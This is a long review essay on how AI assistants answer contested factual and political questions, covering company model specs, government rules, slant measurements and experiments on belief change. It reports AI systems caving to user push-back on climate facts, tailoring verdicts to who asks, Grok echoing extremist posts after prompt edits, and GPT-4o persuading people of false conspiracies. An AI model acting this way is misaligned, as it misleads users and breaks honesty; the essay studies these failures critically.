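OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance built around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. Human agency, another of the values, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An evasive answer is hard to reconcile with either honesty or human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model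 Spec*, judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old.

The 2025 version explicitly separated facts from values. On factual questions, it told the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model was generally to give context without taking a stance, but it was to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When there were several significant views, it was to give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It was to avoid "false neutrality" when no valid opposing view existed. The sample question was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, which is too easy to help much with race. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

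OpenAI also treated neutrality as a default that other companies could change. A business building a product on OpenAI's model could instruct it to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that users might not know about the instruction. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests to measure how well models follow OpenAI's rules for model behavior.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. The constitution applies this reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. When the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, and Anthropic treats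 deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. In late 2025, Anthropic's published instructions also let Claude decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue and explain why. This makes sense for the race claim, as long as the longer answer contains a verdict.

xAI's published prompts have put more weight on distrust of established opinion. In 2025 the company told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That July it added that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The condition about evidence was sound, but evidently it wasn't enough to control what the model did. We can't tell how much this one line contributed, because xAI changed other things at about the same time.

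Google's guidance for the Gemini app favours a range of views over a single opinion on political, religious and moral topics, unless the user asks for a particular perspective. This approach suits questions about values, but it could easily produce false balance if applied to the question of whether humans have subspecies.

The American government also has rules for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two conditions. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars them from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies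 to write these requirements into contracts for language models.

The first condition is a reasonable rule for a fact-checker. The second is harder to apply neutrally, because the order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion. The order criticizes the suppression of facts about race and sex, but it also lists "systemic racism" as one of that ideology's concepts. Whether racism in institutions harms people's health is partly an empirical question, and a truthful answer may have to use the concept. A cautious supplier might train its model to avoid the subject, which would satisfy neither condition. The rules apply only to federal purchases, but a company that sells one model to everyone may find it easier to follow them for all its customers.

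These rules are more similar than their authors' politics would suggest. All of them emphasize accuracy on factual questions, and most include instructions to hold back on disputed values. They give much less guidance on claims that mix facts and values, as contested social-science claims usually do.

### The case for reticence

There are serious reasons to want an assistant to say less. A newspaper columnist with a mistaken view of race is one voice among thousands, but a popular assistant gives similar answers to millions of people, so if it is wrong, it misleads them in the same direction. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) expects AI to become the main way people learn about politics and considers its influence over their beliefs dangerous.

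It is also unclear what entitles a company to this influence. Nobody elected the people who choose the training data and write the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) itself argues against concentrating control of AI in a few hands. Assistants have no record on contested claims that would justify much deference, and even human fact-checkers often disagree with one another.

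Many disputes that look factual are about values. Someone who asks whether immigration is harmful may be asking whose interests should count. An assistant that answers with a wage estimate can implicitly settle that moral question by treating wages as what matters.

I think this last argument is right about values, but it supports separating values from facts rather than withholding both. A reader's comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* makes this case against vague "both sides" answers. The assistant can report the wage estimate, say whose wages it covers, and add that the estimate doesn't settle how much weight to give migrants themselves.

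The argument from scale applies to evasive answers too. If an assistant tells millions of people that the existence of human subspecies is a matter of opinion, it misleads them all in the same direction, just as a wrong verdict would. OpenAI made a related point in 2025 when it called refusal to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda". Stray likewise rejects training an AI to have no effect on beliefs, because it would have to lie to stop people from changing their minds.

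Stray proposes a different standard. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve. This is a good test of whether an assistant has described people's views fairly, but it is less suitable for checking facts. People on one side may approve only if the assistant leaves out findings they dislike, even when it describes their view accurately.

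The objection about doubtful authority is the hardest of these to answer. The natural remedy is for the assistant to show the evidence, name the experts it relies on and say what would change its verdict, so that people don't have to take its word. That won't help the many people who never click a source, and a confident error could mislead them. This risk is a good reason to keep verdicts modest where the evidence is thin, but not to be vague about subspecies, where the evidence is strong and a vague answer would leave people who trust the assistant worse informed.

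## Answers that change with the asker, the wording or the maker

An assistant may give different people different answers to the same question. Suppose two people ask whether humans divide into subspecies, and one is told "no" while the other is told that scientists disagree. The assistant has misinformed the second person, and neither is likely to notice, because each sees only one conversation. A newspaper prints the same article for everyone, so a reader who spots a mistake can point it out to other readers.

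An assistant can properly adapt much of its answer to the person asking. A twelve-year-old needs shorter words and more examples than a geneticist, and a worried parent may need a gentler tone. The assistant can also start with a different interpretation of the claim, as it would for a medical student who asks about race and drug doses. But its verdict on each interpretation, and its confidence in that verdict, should stay the same.

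A user can also legitimately change the verdict by supplying evidence or a good argument. One way to tell evidence from pressure is to ask whether the same message should change the answer if it came from someone with the opposite politics. "That's wrong" contains no evidence, while "I'm a professor of genetics" contains a little, but the assistant can't check whether it's true.

Some variation in answers has nothing to do with the user. Arab News describes a study of about 130,000 posts on X from the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, it sometimes confirmed the destruction in one answer and denied it in another within the same minute. Researchers need to know how much answers vary under the same conditions before they attribute a difference to the asker.

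### When the user disagrees

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London published a report on how well AI models explain climate change. The researchers tested up to 33 models on nine sets of climate and environmental data and 656 questions about climate policy (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*). The best models answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly.

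In tests described in Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model gave way, and accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that every model ended up confirming false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, but Global Issues reports that only some did.

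About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first disagreement. If accuracy started at about 90% and fell by 33 points, the models changed a little over a third of their correct answers overall, and about three in ten at the first challenge. A model that changes its answer after seeing made-up data may be responding to the data rather than to the disagreement, but most of the changes came before anyone had offered any data. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so the test doesn't show how often the models would have changed wrong ones.

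Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, found that a user's doubt did not push three small open models towards false balance on climate change, vaccines or evolution. Cheon kept the question the same but made the user sound neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, then counted phrases that assert the scientific consensus to detect small changes. On climate change, strong scepticism roughly tripled Llama's use of such phrases. Qwen's use rose by less and its tone softened, while Mistral's hardly changed. A judge who compared pairs of Llama's answers rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, so the difference was modest but not only stylistic.

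Mistral's steadiness may not be a strength. Cheon trained a simple classifier to tell from each model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifier's best accuracy was 100% for Llama and Qwen but only 72% for Mistral. Mistral may have held its position because the user's doubt had little effect on its internal activity.

The pattern was different in longer conversations. As a user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama's statements of fact became weaker and its rebuttals of myths became stronger, so the average strength of its answers barely changed. Qwen's answers weakened overall. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths were also slightly weaker in single replies to sceptics.

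The two sets of results are compatible. In Cheon's single-reply test, the user voiced doubt before the model answered, whereas in the UNESCO test, the user rejected an answer the model had just given. Developers train assistants to accept corrections, and "I don't think that's right" looks much like one. The studies also measured different things, and a reply can be worded less firmly but still be correct. Cheon's five-turn result points in the same direction as UNESCO's, but conversation length can't be the main explanation, because most of UNESCO's reversals came at the first disagreement. The models differed too, and Cheon's were far smaller than a leading assistant.

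An assistant that has just said humans have no subspecies should stand by that answer if the user merely objects. If the user brings up Rosenberg's genetic clusters, the assistant can agree that they exist and explain that they support a different sense of the claim.

### Asking for one side

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a request affects a model's answer. They wrote 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle, and put each one to six models ten times. Every prompt stated a belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half also included an instruction to focus on evidence that supported the belief or on evidence that challenged it.

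When users only stated a belief, it made little difference. The answers matched that belief 43 to 57% of the time, depending on the topic, where 50% would mean no effect. Asking for one side's evidence had a much larger effect, with models giving the answer the instruction pointed to 63 to 84% of the time.

On factual questions, a model that always told the truth would still have followed the instruction 50% of the time, because the instruction pointed to the true answer in half of the prompts. The models followed it 68% of the time on whether gravity makes objects fall, and 75% of the time on whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. If they were always right when the instruction pointed to the truth, they gave the false answer in about 36% of the remaining gravity prompts and half of the remaining triangle prompts.

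Some models justified a "no" about triangles by switching to another sense of the claim, bringing up curved surfaces, on which the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. An assistant could do the same with race, giving a "yes" based on ancestry clusters to someone who asks for support and a "no" based on subspecies to someone who asks for a challenge. Each answer would be defensible, but the two people would come away with opposite beliefs about what the evidence shows.

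Gemini 3 Pro followed the instruction most often (84%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least often (59%). Setting the models to reason for longer made no real difference. Newer models have since replaced both. The prompts were also artificial, because each followed a request for one-sided evidence with a demand for a one-word answer. Someone preparing for a debate has a good reason to want only one side, and the assistant should help. But it can supply that evidence and still give its usual verdict when asked whether the claim is true.

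### Who is asking

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as border security and affirmative action. They made each request 100 times, each time describing the asker as a different invented American, with an age, sex, occupation and other details. A program converted the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. The average score across models was 0.86. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest, at 0.67, and Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.91.

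As a control, the researchers gave each model the same topic, genetically modified food, and the same invented person 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, answers varied more between people than across these repeats. But when the researchers compared the organisations and other named things in the answers, this was true of only 14 models, about what chance would produce. The description of the user probably changes what most models emphasise, but the evidence that it changes the facts they draw on is weaker. The control is also a weak baseline because it covers only one topic and one person.

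A similarity score also can't show whether the verdict changed. Two accurate answers that select different facts may score low, while "immigrants commit more crime" and "immigrants don't commit more crime" may score high because their wording is nearly the same.

The individual answers are more informative. When Banyas and colleagues asked whether the border between the United States and Mexico is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave people under 21 simpler explanations, comparing border documents to a library card, which is a reasonable adjustment. Qwen3-Max began some answers with border enforcement and others with geography. The people whose answers began with enforcement had an average age of 39, compared with 21 for the others, and fewer of them were women (51% against 64%), though a person's sex is no reason to begin with enforcement.

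The campaign group Global Witness ran a test closer to fact-checking in *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), comparing how chatbots answered two invented users with different outlooks. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that Grok gave climate denial content to a user it took to be anti-science, and that ChatGPT was also inconsistent. According to Radio Free's *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies denial and disinformation* (2025), ChatGPT added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics, while Meta AI recommended similar sources to both users. Two invented users are a small sample, but Meta AI's answers show that a chatbot given a user's outlook does not always tailor its sources to it.

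Accuracy also varies with the language of the question. In the UNESCO tests, models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Someone who asks about the climate in Swahili is therefore nearly twice as likely to get a wrong answer as someone who asks in English.

### How researchers measure political slant

Researchers often give models political questionnaires. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, an online quiz that matches German voters with parties. They found that larger models leaned further left, and that the language of the questions also affected the results.

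Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 measures from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions. This let them place the models on the same scales as legislators, justices and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their strong positions cancelled out. A model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because it implies a neutral point that nobody has defined. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also conclude that a single left–right scale is not enough.

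Questionnaires make an assistant choose an answer it might never volunteer, so some developers use paired prompts instead. They send the model similar requests from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy, and check whether it helps both equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for the same 1,350 pairs used to measure the refusal rates mentioned earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

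The comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic tested its own models with their standing instructions, which it had recently revised to encourage even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the replies. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Two models can also agree because both misplace the political centre in the same way. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning.

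OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model grades the replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Replies showed little bias when questions were neutral and a moderate amount when they were emotionally charged, more for charged liberal questions than for charged conservative ones.

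OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could show bias. The test compared only OpenAI's own models and left out answers that use web search, which many factual answers now do.

A third method is to ask readers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings that 10,007 Americans gave to answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans both thought that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford GSB adds that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly every model's answer. They rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Anthropic's test also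 put Gemini ahead of GPT-5, which is some evidence that the two methods measure something related.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested Stray's earlier proposal that both sides should approve of an answer equally. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate AI answers. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from the liberal side on average. Grok's did not, leaning liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best, with an average gap in approval of less than five percentage points. People liked these answers nearly as much as ones that argued only for their own side.

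### When the parties disagree about the facts

Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions that depend on values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and left out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. If a large share of one party rejects a well-supported finding, an accurate answer will get less approval from that party. A test based on approval, or on distance from the midpoint between the parties, would count the accurate answer as slanted.

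One view is that an answer that follows the evidence can't be biased, whichever party it favors. If neutrality meant staying midway between the parties, either party could move the neutral answer by changing its claims. The executive order on "woke" AI described earlier appears partly consistent with this view, since it requires both truthful answers to factual questions and ideological neutrality.

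Critics reply that the experts themselves may be slanted. *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (2026), an essay on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, objects that models treat mainstream climate science as settled. Its author temporarily shifted models' answers by giving them alternative sources, and suggests using federal purchasing and regulation to make the shift last. The experiment is weak evidence that the models had been wrong, because a model can follow the documents it is given whether or not they are sound. Collins and colleagues also got bad physics answers from ChatGPT by telling it to trust fringe papers.

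The general worry is more serious in fields with thinner evidence than climate science. Clark's survey found that psychology professors keep quiet about some conclusions their colleagues consider taboo, so experts in such a field may agree less than they appear to. An assistant should therefore give more weight to agreement backed by published evidence it can describe than to agreement alone.

An assistant can agree with experts on the facts and still give a slanted answer if it mentions only findings that help one side, uses one side's vocabulary, or treats a fact as enough to justify a policy.

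A fairer test of slant would compare an assistant's answers with the evidence rather than with the parties' positions. Suppose it judges 50 well-supported findings that tend to embarrass the left and 50 that tend to embarrass the right. If it wrongly rejects ten of the first group and two of the second, it has a slant. If it judges them all correctly, it has no slant, even if one party dislikes more of its answers. Both sides may dislike part of an accurate answer on the race claim, because humans have no subspecies but genes do carry information about continental ancestry.

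Grok's answers about climate change show the risk of a model giving weight to minority views for the sake of balance. In Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler says that Grok 3 promoted fringe views that earlier versions had not. When a reporter asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had tried to make it "politically neutral" and that this could amplify climate scepticism. This explanation is plausible, but a chatbot's account of its own training is poor evidence of what the company did.

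### When the maker changes the instructions

Grok 4 was the most consistent model across users in the ConsistencyAI test, but a company can still change a consistent model's answers for all users at once. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message.

In May 2025 Grok began replying to unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. Elon Musk had made similar claims. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. It did not say who had made the change. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, require review before anyone could change them and monitor its answers around the clock.

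The following month, Musk publicly scolded Grok for citing Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog that he was suing. In July, xAI added the "politically incorrect" line described in the previous section, and Grok made its antisemitic posts. Outsiders could see that line because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts.

xAI apologised but gave a different cause. It said that an update to code outside the language model had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. These told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok had therefore echoed extremist posts by users. If so, the company had in effect instructed its assistant to be sycophantic, and the maker's change made the answers depend more on the asker. Outsiders could read the published prompts but not the rest of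 the system, so they couldn't confirm this account.

Editing the instructions can also improve the answers. Anthropic reports that system prompts can substantially affect even-handedness, and in the Polarization Research Lab's study, a short request for neutrality reduced the slant readers perceived, especially among Republicans. But someone who gets a different verdict a week later usually can't tell whether the evidence has changed or only the instructions. A company could make this clearer by publishing each change to the instructions with its date and the answers to a fixed set of contested questions before and after it.

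## Whether the answers change what people believe

Most of the good or harm an assistant's verdict does depends on whether the person who asked for it believes it. To test this, researchers usually ask people how strongly they believe a claim, show them an assistant's answer or let them talk to the assistant, and then ask again. Most of the experiments use news headlines or conspiracy theories, which are much more clear-cut than claims about race or immigration.

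### Short fact-checks

An early experiment gave discouraging results. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by humans, and some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The rest could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks.

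The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them and barely changed it when viewing them was optional. Neither difference was statistically significant.

ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. The human fact-checks had worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by about 16 points, and ChatGPT could do little of that because it confirmed so few of them.

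ChatGPT's mistakes did influence people. Belief in the true headlines that it called false fell by 13 points. Belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, although there were only two of these. When unsure, ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it, and some readers may have taken this as mild support.

People who chose to see ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even when ChatGPT had correctly called them false. They may have chosen fact-checks mostly for headlines they already found believable, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks misled them.

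More recent systems do better. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran two experiments with 705 Americans, using chatbots built on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The chatbots' verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The table shows how much trust changed on average.

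| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrong verdicts moved people about as far as right ones when the headline was true, but less when it was false, perhaps because some people had good reasons to doubt the headline. Everyone used a chatbot between the two ratings, so the experiments can't show how much the ratings would have changed without one. But merely rating a headline twice is unlikely to raise trust after one verdict and lower it after another.

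The "unverifiable" verdicts mostly lowered trust, whereas ChatGPT's unsure replies in the 2024 experiment had raised belief in false headlines. This may be because "unverifiable" sounds like a criticism of the headline, while "it is possible that" sounds like a partial endorsement. Either way, an assistant that abstains can still change what people believe. It can reduce this risk by saying that its lack of an answer is not evidence for or against the claim.

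*@Grok Is This True?*, the study of fact-checking requests on X, also includes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. The 2024 result therefore probably had more to do with GPT-3.5 than with how people respond to AI fact-checks in general.

How an assistant writes its answer matters too. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. The responses were brief or detailed and expressed low, medium or high confidence. The detailed ones included more facts, statistics and citations. Participants rated their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100% but couldn't choose 50%, so they had to take a side.

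Detailed answers with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also shifted how strongly people held their beliefs, but persuaded fewer people to change sides. This suggests that an assistant doesn't need to overstate its confidence to be believed.

People moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and more often when the AI expressed low confidence. In many of these cases they had misunderstood which side the AI was on, so even a hedged answer should make its verdict easy to find.

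### Trust and partisanship

People may judge a fact-check by who made it. In the survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?*, when the researchers identified the model, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

He and colleagues tested political slant without a famous name, using two chatbots. They restricted one mostly to left-leaning outlets, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other to right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. They told each chatbot to express a matching political outlook. Most participants noticed the slant, but it hardly affected how they responded, except to true headlines that favoured the other side. In the first experiment, trust in these headlines rose less when people thought the chatbot's politics were far from their own.

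The two results are easier to reconcile if people react more to a chatbot's brand than to its slant. Many Americans have an opinion of Elon Musk, and they may apply it to Grok before they read its answer. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study had no such reputation. The researchers also told both chatbots to cite established fact-checkers where possible, which kept most verdicts accurate whichever outlets the chatbots used.

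Politics had a larger effect on which chatbot people chose. In the second experiment, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, so choosing it was a small disadvantage. Users of X divide between Grok and Perplexity along similar political lines. If assistants' factual answers came to differ more, these preferences could divide people's beliefs even if everyone responded to the answers in the same way.

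Trust also depends on what people already believe. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to check claims about the climate. People tended to find its answers more credible if they already accepted the scientific consensus, followed the subject closely, knew ChatGPT well or were younger. So the people whose beliefs most need correcting may be the least inclined to trust the correction. But finding an answer credible is different from being persuaded by it, and the experiments with conversations show that people who distrust AI can still change their minds.

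### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Research on longer conversations began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans in the study described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A model summarised the theory in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, which had received their reasons, then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to the model about something else.

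The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, or 16 points for someone who started at 80. Participants in the first of the two experiments answered again after ten days and after two months, and the effect was still there.

The published analysis contained errors. Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the code did not screen participants exactly as the paper described, and that a file-merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reran the analysis from the raw data and reported that the results were similar in direction, statistical significance and size. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers with complete ratings, instead of the original 2,190 participants, and the reduction in belief is still about 20%.

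The same team has since found the effect in new samples, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis, though replications by unconnected teams would be better still. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the conversation, changing one feature at a time to find out why it works. The table gives the average fall in belief on the 100-point scale.

| Version | Fall in belief |
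|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4, 1,290 people)** | |
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2, 903 people)** | |
| Original conversation | 14.6 |
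| One message tailored to the person's belief | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the others, and relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. The instruction removed evidence, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which of these matters most. The first experiment was also too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points between versions, so it could have missed a small effect of friendliness or length.

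With the control group's change subtracted, the single message was about 79% as effective as the whole conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for ordinary fact-checking, where people often read one answer and leave. But the AI in this experiment knew which theory each person believed and why. Someone who types "Does race have a biological basis?" usually gives no reasons, so an assistant has to guess why they asked.

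Although belief fell by 15 points on average, most people didn't change their minds. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had thought their theory was more likely true than false thought it was more likely false after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most of the others still thought the theory was probably true.

People did not need to trust AI much for their beliefs to weaken. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 (2,594 people in total) and found that belief fell by about 2 more points for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. Among people with fairly low trust, it still fell by nearly 11 points. In another study with the same method, Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and their belief fell by a similar amount.

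Participants whose friends and family mostly shared their theory still moved by about 7 points compared with the control group. However, they had the conversation away from those friends and family, and the experiment measured belief immediately afterwards, so it can't show what happened when they next discussed the theory at home.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) studied this social setting with 1,265 people around the 2024 American presidential election. A model that tailored its messages to each person, and had safeguards to keep its information accurate, moved people's beliefs towards the truth. This is some evidence that an accurate assistant can make people's beliefs more accurate even when they also see other people's opinions.

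### Beliefs tied to a political party

The effects are smaller for at least one politically charged belief. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election to talk with an AI. In one version of the conversation, the AI tailored its facts to each person's claim. In another, it also tailored its arguments to the person's values, but this addition made no significant difference.

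*Supplementary Materials for Dialogues on Democracy* reports that, in the second experiment's preregistered sample, the factual conversation lowered people's confidence in their own specific claim by 3.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about cats and dogs. It also produced a 2.8-point drop in the belief that fraud had changed the outcome. Other analyses of the same experiments give reductions of up to about 5 points.

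Another group talked to an AI that called their fraud claim false without giving facts or reasons. Their confidence in that claim didn't change, but their belief that fraud had changed the outcome fell by 3.3 points, about as much as after the factual conversation. Facts therefore seem to have been necessary to reduce confidence in a specific claim, while disagreement alone slightly weakened the general belief.

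In the first experiment, 15% of the people assigned to the factual chat dropped out, compared with 7% of those who got the simple disagreement in the same chat window. If the most annoyed people left, the factual chat would look more persuasive than it was. Dropout rates in the second experiment were much more even.

It isn't clear why these effects were so much smaller than those for conspiracy theories in general. Party loyalty may be part of the reason, but the participants were also older, with an average age of 56, and came from a different survey company. Hopkins and colleagues found that belief in fraud fell most among the people who had held it most strongly, which doesn't fit well with the idea that committed partisans can't be persuaded.

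For contested social-science claims, a change of 3 to 5 points may be more realistic to expect than 15, because views on immigration and race are more closely tied to party politics than views on the moon landing are. On the other hand, people who ask an assistant a question have at least some interest in the answer, whereas the researchers recruited people who already believed a false claim and then argued with them.

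### Whether people learn to judge for themselves

An assistant could correct people's false beliefs without making them better at spotting new false claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In each of three phases, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and then judged new items without help.

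People's accuracy improved by an average of 21% when the chatbot helped them. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the AI and lost some of their own ability.

That explanation may be wrong. Participants also judged some items at the start of each session, before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on those showed no significant change over the month. If they had lost a skill, it would probably have declined there too. They may instead have been tired or less careful after a long conversation. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study could not show how accuracy would have changed without it, and each person judged only a few items per session.

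The study is better evidence that the chatbot taught people nothing lasting than that it harmed them. It also concerned telling real pictures from artificial ones, which requires noticing visual flaws or checking where a picture came from and has little to do with social science. Someone who has seen an assistant separate the meanings of "race has a biological basis" might learn to do the same with "intelligence is genetic", but the study doesn't show whether people do.

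### When the assistant argues for something false

Facts make an AI persuasive, but people can't easily check them during a conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the person who sets up the model wants it to mislead. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

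GPT-4o was about equally persuasive in both directions. In the first two experiments, belief rose by 12 to 14 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12 to 13 when it argued against it. Removing the model's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version misled people just as readily.

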